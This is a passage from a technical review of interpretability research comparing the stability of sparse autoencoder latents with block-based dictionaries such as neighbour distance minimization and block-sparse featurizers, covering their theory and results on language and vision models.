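Another explanation is harder to exclude. All runs may learn from activations whose variance is concentrated in the same directions, so their latents could cover similar subspaces without sharing any underlying features. The evidence against this is that unstable latents occupy distinctive directions, since a classifier trained on the directions of one run could identify the unstable latents of another almost as well as those of its own run. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

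Those could still be directions in which the activations vary little, so that the reconstruction error only weakly constrains training. When the researchers gave such directions more weight in the loss, instability fell, as expected under this explanation, but the explained variance also fell substantially. Low variance and a free choice of axes may both contribute to the instability.

Two further experiments help rule out a simple failure of training. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents collapsed, so reproducible latents depend on structure the network has learned. The researchers also built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

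### How much data reproducible latents need

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared only if its input weights and output direction both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs.

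| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, so an SAE can accurately reproduce a network's activations long before its individual latents settle.

In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same initial values. If so, changing the amount of data alters most latents even when the seed stays the same, and runs from different seeds might agree even less. Finding the highest agreement one can expect would require two runs on the full 500 million tokens.

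Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that every optimal SAE has the same latents, apart from their order. Block ambiguity would violate this assumption, so the theorem cannot show whether more data would eventually remove the disagreement.

### The case for single directions

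In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that representations consist of single directions, which they call atoms. They assume that each representation is a sum of at most K atoms with non-negative strengths. If every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the atoms form the only efficient dictionary. Any other dictionary that describes the representations exactly must either contain at least as many directions and use more of them at a time, or use at least 2K directions for some inputs.

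Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist. Its conditions also exclude the feature families in dispute. Any 2K atoms must be linearly independent, but seven weekday directions in one plane are not. Features must also occur in every combination, which mutually exclusive features never do.

A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. It guarantees that such an SAE recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the atoms beyond its capacity. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as i^−1.5, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the cube root of the SAE's size. For 131,072 latents, that is about 50, up to a constant factor. Simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

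This theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

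These results contradict the idea that SAE latents are mostly arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence against blocks. Peng and colleagues use the same threshold of 0.7, at which four latents evenly spaced around a plane are enough to match any direction in it. The large stable majority that Gerasimov and colleagues found is also compatible with a mixture of single features and small blocks.

The theory also offers an explanation for feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction for words starting with "ap" was a mixture of 0.84 parts "ap" and 0.34 parts "a", and no latent covered all words starting with "a". An SAE with 131,072 latents again had a separate latent for "a". The smaller SAEs kept the "a" latent when the researchers allowed them as many active latents as the largest one, so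 too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause. The mixture weights depend on the assumption that the latents of the largest SAE are the true atoms.

Peng and colleagues argue that correlated activations of atoms can produce the curves in representations even if the directions themselves are unrelated. They report that small sets of latents reproduce manifolds for dates and colours.

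### Observations that would separate the two views

A stricter matching test would help show whether the proper unit is a single direction or a block. If it is a single direction, the cosine similarity between matching latents from different runs should approach 1 as data and dictionary size grow, provided the number of active latents is right. If it is a block, the subspaces should converge while the directions inside them still vary between runs. Researchers could check this first on the weekdays by projecting the latents from many runs onto the known plane and comparing their angles.

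Peng and colleagues expect too strict a limit on the number of active latents to produce mixtures, but in the seed study, raising the limit from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents. This is evidence against the atomic account of this layer, unless the true number of active features is close to 32 or lower. Training a much larger TopK SAE with a range of limits could show whether instability falls to near zero at any of them.

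One can also examine how the strengths of two latents vary together. The uniqueness theorem requires that two atoms be able to take almost any combination of strengths. But at a given intensity, the size of one coordinate of a circle largely determines the size of the other.

Interventions do not easily distinguish a two-dimensional block from a set of single directions. Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral's answers follow the angle on a circle, which fits a two-dimensional block. But seven weekday latents could produce the same intermediate positions if neighbouring days were active together. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to activate two days that are far apart on the circle. In a two-dimensional block, their directions partly cancel and the result may point to a day between them, whereas separate latents should leave both days readable.

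## Dictionaries built from blocks, 2025 to 2026

If a network represents some features as circles or curved surfaces, a dictionary can give each one a block of directions instead of covering it with many single latents. Several research groups have built such dictionaries since 2025. One method divides the activation space into blocks that together fill it exactly, as ISA does. Most others learn far more blocks than could be linearly independent and use only a few for each activation.

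### Dividing the space by nearest neighbours

The closest relative of ISA among these methods is neighbour distance minimization (NDM), which Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, introduced. NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R that rotates the activations, and divides the new coordinates into groups, each of which spans a subspace. Let ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ be the part of activation n that lies in subspace s after the rotation. For N activations, NDM chooses R to minimize

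(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ min_{m≠n} dist( ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₘ⁽ˢ⁾ ).

An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each subspace. The sum is small when activations have close neighbours in all of them.

Huang and Hahn start from groups of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous word. Suppose features a and b exclude each other, c and d exclude each other, the two pairs are independent, and each feature has its own axis. In the plane of a and b, all points then lie on the two axes. In the plane of a and c, points also fill the area between the axes, because a and c can be active together. For 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and 0.005 in a square of side 1. The correct grouping therefore gives much shorter distances, so NDM can find families of exclusive features. The usual ISA likelihood does not favour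 grouping such features.

The objective also has a heuristic link to independence. Short distances indicate concentrated data and therefore low entropy. Total correlation is the sum of the subspace entropies minus the entropy of the whole activation, and it is zero only when the subspaces are independent. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged, so lowering the subspace entropies also lowers the total correlation. But NDM adds the distances themselves, while a standard entropy estimator would add their logarithms, weighted by the dimension of each subspace. The minimum of NDM's objective therefore need not be the most independent partition.

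Gradient descent cannot learn the number and sizes of the subspaces. NDM therefore starts with small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs. If this value, divided by the combined dimension of the pair, exceeds a threshold, the algorithm merges the two and continues training R. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. Póczos and colleagues used mutual information in a similar way to group ICA outputs. Like their method, NDM can miss a dependence that involves three subspaces but no two of them.

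In a synthetic test, Huang and Hahn trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and NDM recovered both subspaces from the activations alone. Each group of 20 features took up about five dimensions, so a block can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features exclude one another.

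### Subspaces in known circuits

The true subspaces of language models are not known, so Huang and Hahn used two circuits, or mechanisms, that earlier researchers had worked out in GPT-2 Small. One predicts which of two people a sentence should name next, and the other completes a range of years with a later year. The test covered five pieces of information that these circuits use, such as the previous token and the last two digits of the starting year.

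For each piece of information, they replaced the activation in one subspace with its value from an input where that information differed, and measured how much the model's answer changed. If a single subspace holds the information, nearly all of the effect should come from that subspace. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for the whole effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

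Averaged over the five tests and three ways of scaling the effects, NDM scored 0.71. Subspaces made by clustering SAE latents scored 0.56, principal components at most 0.38 and random subspaces 0.21. On the test involving the name of the sentence's subject, however, NDM scored lower than the SAE clusters before scaling (0.50 compared with 0.74). Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using the results of these same tests, so its average of 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

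The subspaces often had a consistent meaning. In layer 4, separate subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to two larger language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from its training. Qwen copied from the prompt about 60% of the time.

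To interfere with the learned answer, the researchers took activations from a prompt in which an invented name replaced Planck's throughout. When they inserted these activations into one 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen, the model always copied from the prompt. Activations from a prompt that instead disrupted copying had no effect in this subspace. Interventions in a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. These results suggest that the partition separates two mechanisms, although the full circuits in these models are unknown.

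### A sparse sum of points in subspaces

The subspaces in NDM are perpendicular, and their dimensions must add up to the dimension of the activation. GPT-2's 768 dimensions can hold at most 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions, the smallest size that Huang and Hahn used. So few subspaces may suit broad variables that are present at every token, but they leave no room for thousands of specific, rare features.

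Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) for that case. The researchers, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, model an activation as

x = Σ_{g∈S} z_gD_g + ε.

The rows of D_g are b perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of block g. The vector z_g holds the b coordinates of a point in that subspace, S is the small set of active blocks, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The formula resembles Cardoso's sum of independent vectors, but most blocks are zero at any time. The blocks together can also have many more dimensions than the activation.

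To derive a training objective, Fel and colleagues assume that each block is independently inactive with probability 1 − π. If the block is active, its coordinates are spread evenly over a ball of radius R. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code then minimizes

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

where λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π] and V is the volume of the ball. The first term comes from the Gaussian noise. The second comes from the prior, because an inactive block contributes log(1 − π) to the log-probability and an active one contributes log π − log V. The position inside the ball makes no difference, so the penalty depends only on how many blocks are active.

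For a two-dimensional block with π = 0.01 and R = 1, λ is about 5.7σ², so a block is worth activating if it reduces the squared error by more than 11.5σ². This threshold depends on the unit of measurement, because the derivation compares a probability at zero with a probability density elsewhere. Expressing the same data in a unit ten times smaller raises λ to 10.3σ². The derivation therefore supports penalizing the number of active blocks, but does not determine how large the penalty per block should be.

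If the prior density inside an active block instead falls exponentially with the block's norm, the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of block norms. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used the same sum in their ISA likelihood for photographs.

### Choosing blocks by their norms

Finding the best set of active blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general. Fel and colleagues therefore use encoders that approximate it in one pass:

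- The vanilla BSF computes all coordinates with a learned linear map and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. Its encoder and decoder are separate.
- The Grassmannian BSF requires the directions inside each block to be perpendicular and of unit length. It uses the same directions to encode and decode, apart from one learned scaling factor.
- The Group Lasso BSF shortens each block by a learned threshold θ and sets it to zero if its norm is below θ. Training also penalizes the sum of the norms.

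With θ = 1, the Group Lasso BSF changes a block with coordinates (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2), which reduces its norm from 5 to 4 without changing its direction. Given the blocks (3, 4) and (4.5, 0) and k = 1, the vanilla BSF keeps (3, 4), although the other block has the largest single coordinate. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a block's coordinates must be selected together because the block would otherwise break up into single features.

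The coordinates can also be negative, unlike the coefficients of most SAEs, so two directions are enough for a full circle around zero.

Rotating the coordinates inside a block changes nothing that the model can observe. For any orthogonal b × b matrix Q,

z_gD_g = (z_gQᵀ)(QD_g).

The block's contribution to the activation and its norm stay the same, so the encoder selects the same blocks. ISA has the same block ambiguity after whitening. Because no individual coordinate has a special meaning, Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each block's contributions and use the resulting axes for display. As in ISA, the norm gives the strength of a concept and the position inside the block gives its version.

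In a vanilla BSF, stretching an axis can change a block's norm, and therefore which blocks are selected, without changing the block's contribution. The Grassmannian BSF avoids this by fixing the lengths of the directions, much as whitening does in ISA.

### Recovery when the answer is known

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on synthetic data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, so together they needed nearly twice as many dimensions as were available. Each data point was the sum of four features. The researchers matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed (R²).

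The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of an oracle that was given the active features and their subspaces. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though the researchers allowed it one of its best-fitting latents for each dimension a feature needed. This is strong evidence that BSFs can recover overcomplete blocks when the data fit their assumptions, as these data closely did. Every point had exactly four active features, and features were combined at random. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at the best setting found in a search.

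Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested BSFs independently of the original group in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks on similar data and obtained an average R² of 0.77. This was well below the original figures, but an SAE with the same number of parameters, which uses single directions, reached only 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When the blocks were dependent, with some features tending to appear together, the best SAE grouping fell to 0.59, while the BSF stayed at 0.77.

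The main failure was that some features split across two blocks, which held nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Giving the BSF exactly as many blocks as there were features did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Across ten runs with different random seeds, every feature occupied a single block in at least one run, so splitting does not seem inherent in any of the shapes.

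Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks first learned similar parts of the feature and then moved apart. They suspect each block specializes in what distinguishes it from the other, but say they do not fully understand the process. They then changed the selection rule so that blocks with overlapping directions compete for the same feature. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated features.

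### How large the blocks should be

Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so reconstruction error cannot determine block size. Fel and colleagues instead estimated how many bits it takes to describe an activation of DINOv3, a vision model, to a given accuracy. The description includes the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Listing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block had three dimensions, listing the 48 active directions individually, out of 24,576, would take about 497 bits.

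The researchers trained 288 featurizers with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. A model with one-dimensional blocks is an SAE. They allowed the description to lose 20% of the variance, which barely affected image classification and segmentation. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions for the Grassmannian BSF. For the vanilla BSF, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were best in some settings. Fel and colleagues warn that the differences near the minimum description length are small, and rely on the general advantage of blocks rather than on an exact size.

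The comparison also favours blocks in one respect. It keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so a dictionary of four-dimensional blocks has four times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. With these numbers fixed, listing the active blocks takes the same number of bits for both, and the saving from 497 to 164 bits does not apply. The largest SAE had 32,768 directions and the largest block dictionaries had 131,072, so an SAE with 131,072 directions would have been a useful addition.

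Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block used. They report an average stable rank between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions, and conclude that the typical concept in DINOv3 is about three-dimensional. Stable rank gives little weight to directions much weaker than the strongest one. By effective rank, another measure in the same study, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions. The estimate of three therefore depends on how much variance a direction must carry to count.

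It is also unclear whether each block corresponds to one concept. If two independent features are each active 1% of the time, the activation rates of separate blocks would add up to 2%, while a shared block would be active 1.99% of the time. A penalty on active blocks therefore slightly favours merging the features, although ISA would keep them separate. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in one three-dimensional block.

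They tried to prevent such merging by offering blocks of one, two and three dimensions. Large blocks were then selected too often because their norms were larger, and after they corrected for size, small blocks were selected too often. A good assignment of features to blocks would have lowered the loss, but training never found it.

### Curves, light and pretzels

Researchers first found curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. These are neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. Researchers later found SAE latents that respond to curves at orientations in the gaps between those ranges. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that responds to curves at every orientation.

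As a synthetic curve rotates through a full turn, the block's contribution contains waves with one, two and three cycles, which carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To check that the method did not create the two- and three-cycle waves, the researchers kept only the one-cycle part of the input and added noise. The other two waves then fell to 0.04% each. The two-cycle wave repeats every half turn, which explains why some of the known neurons cannot distinguish a curve from its 180-degree rotation.

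When orientations are evenly distributed, cos θ and cos 2θ are uncorrelated, but cos θ determines cos 2θ, so all these waves belong in the same ISA block.

Fel and colleagues searched DINOv3 for blocks related to lighting by rendering twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions. The norm of one block followed the brightness of the scene, and that of another followed the amount of shadow. Each block responded the same way across different objects, so it probably does not represent a particular shape. The researchers picked these two blocks because they varied with lighting, so the result does not show that most blocks have such a clear meaning.

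Single blocks also identified image classes better than single SAE latents did. However, the researchers fitted the most useful direction inside every block for each class, and a larger block gives this fit more freedom. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, they changed the position inside a block for pretzels, which changed the shapes and knots of the generated pretzels. This is an intervention on the model, but the evidence consists of example images.

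The evidence from real models is less favourable for finding one block per concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a set of features.

### Blocks in language models

Most of the successful examples come from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language or video would not match the structure of those representations. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a less technical account, Fel, Kowal and Byun also expect other domains to need their own variants.

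Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a similar method for language models, a subspace-aware SAE that selects whole groups of directions. The analyst sets the maximum number of dimensions per group, and a training penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) encourages groups to use fewer.

Their theory explains when single directions become inefficient. If a feature has d dimensions and an SAE can use only k < d latents for it at a time, the number of latents needed for a maximum error ε grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a three-dimensional feature and one latent at a time, reducing the error to a tenth takes at least about 100 times as many latents. If the SAE can use three latents at a time, it needs only three in total for that feature. Many SAEs allow dozens of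 active latents, so this limit matters mainly when other features use most of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a penalty on the sum of coefficients can reward adding latents even when a basis already spans the feature. Michaud and colleagues observed this tiling on a circle, and the proof extends it to spheres of any dimension. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

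In Mistral 7B, for example, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of an ordinary SAE and eight groups of their own model that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important latents accounted for 28% of the selected latents' activity, while the two most important groups accounted for 67% of the total group norm. In the strongest group, the average positions of the months formed a ring in calendar order. The representation of months was therefore much more concentrated in their model than in the SAE, though still not confined to one group.

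On GPT-2 and Mistral, their model also showed less absorption, a failure in which a narrow latent replaces a broad one on some inputs where both should be active. With matched budgets on GPT-2, the model predicted the members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates but reconstructed activations less well.

*From directions to regions* (Shafran and colleagues, 2026) proposed using a mixture of factor analysers for language models. The mixture assumes that each activation comes from one of many local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. In Fel and colleagues' terms, it is a block model with exactly one active block.

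On their synthetic data, the mixture reconstructed only 38% of the variance of each feature. This is expected, because there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four features from 128, and the mixture would need a separate region for each. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but allowed several to contribute at once, the score rose to 88%. The subspaces were therefore useful, and most of the error came from the rule for combining them. The low score is weak evidence about language models, because it is not known whether their activations are better described as sums of features or as separate regions.

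The same test included SMixAE, an autoencoder that Francel (2026) designed to find curved features in language models. It scored 0.71 in its original form and 0.85 after Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and replaced its selection rule with their own. Here too, the developers of BSFs modified a competing method and scored it on a test built around the assumptions of BSFs.

### Teaching a block what to contain

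A block has room for a whole concept, but training may still spread the concept over several blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, tried to prevent this with labelled images. They kept the architecture of the vanilla BSF and applied it to DINOv3. The method works in two stages:

1. For each object category, it collects the activations of image patches that show the object, and uses their strongest directions to initialize one block.
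2. After a period of ordinary training, it assigns blocks to each category and adds two losses. One rewards a block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings. The other rewards a block for being active on the object and inactive elsewhere.

The first of these quantities, which the researchers call capture, measures how much information about an object one block contains. With 4,096 blocks of 12 dimensions, the best block of a vanilla BSF captured 21.4% of the difference between an object and its surroundings. Guided training doubled this to 42.8%, but reduced the variance explained from 80.4% to 76.9%. Initialization alone raised capture to only 23.6%, so most of the improvement came from the object losses.

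Neither ordinary nor guided training therefore gathers most of the information about an object into one block. This is not necessarily a failure, because a good dictionary might use separate features for the fur, shape, colour and lighting that distinguish a dog from its background in a photograph. Comparing blocks with object labels shows whether they match categories that people have named, but the network need not represent each category as a unit.

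Guidance also made the blocks easier to describe. Chang and Krutsylo tested models with only 75 blocks. They showed the language model GPT-6.1 Sol pairs of strongly activating image regions without revealing which method had produced each pair. It identified a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs from the guided model, 67.9% from a BSF trained with the same object losses but without the special initialization and adaptive loss weights, and 59.9% from the vanilla BSF. The guided model also ranked first with a second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

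To test whether the effect extends beyond the labels used in training, they withheld about half of the categories and then looked for the best block for each withheld category. These blocks detected 66.1% of the images containing the object, compared with 57.2% for the vanilla BSF, both at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The improvement is modest, and choosing the blocks required labels for the withheld categories.

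These results, like most of those above, come from the method's developers. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied the original BSFs independently, but they also used the study to introduce their own selection rule.

### Where the theory of ISA stops applying

The table compares the assumptions of the main methods with those of ISA.

| Method | Active blocks per input | Total dimension of the blocks | What the fit rewards | Block size |
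|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | All | Equal to the data | Independence, through an assumed density | Fixed or estimated |
| NDM | All | Equal to the data | Close neighbours in each block | Found by merging |
| BSF | A few | Can exceed the data | Reconstruction from few blocks | Set by hand |
| Subspace-aware SAE | A few | Can exceed the data | Reconstruction from few blocks of low rank | Upper limit set by hand |
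| Mixture of factor analysers | One | Can exceed the data | Likelihood of a mixture | Set by hand |

Theis's uniqueness theorem applies to invertible mixtures of independent, irreducible blocks. NDM's setting is close to this. If the true blocks are independent and perpendicular, the theorem guarantees that they are unique, but not that they give the smallest neighbour distances. NDM also cannot find blocks that meet at an oblique angle unless the data are whitened first.

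The theorem applies even less to BSFs because they are overcomplete, and no equally general result covers independent blocks in that case. Fel and colleagues derive their penalty for a dictionary that is already known, so their result describes how to choose a code but does not show that training will find the right subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their objective recovers a subspace in an idealized case with a single feature, so their proof does not address how to separate several features.

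Even with the correct dictionary, the usual guarantee of finding the active blocks applies only when few blocks are active. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that the number of active blocks is below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest cosine similarity between directions in different blocks. In 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 32,768 blocks has a μ of at least about 0.036, so the condition allows at most 14 active blocks. Fel and colleagues used up to 64. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed with that many.

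BSFs assume independent blocks in their prior, but training does not include a test of whether the learned blocks are independent or irreducible. An analyst could test this afterwards by estimating the mutual information between blocks and running ordinary ICA inside each one. If ICA splits a three-dimensional block into independent coordinates, the block is probably a bundle of single features. The test should use the coordinates from before the selection step and include inputs on which the block is inactive. Otherwise, two independent but rare features would appear to exclude each other, because at least one of them must be active whenever their shared block is.
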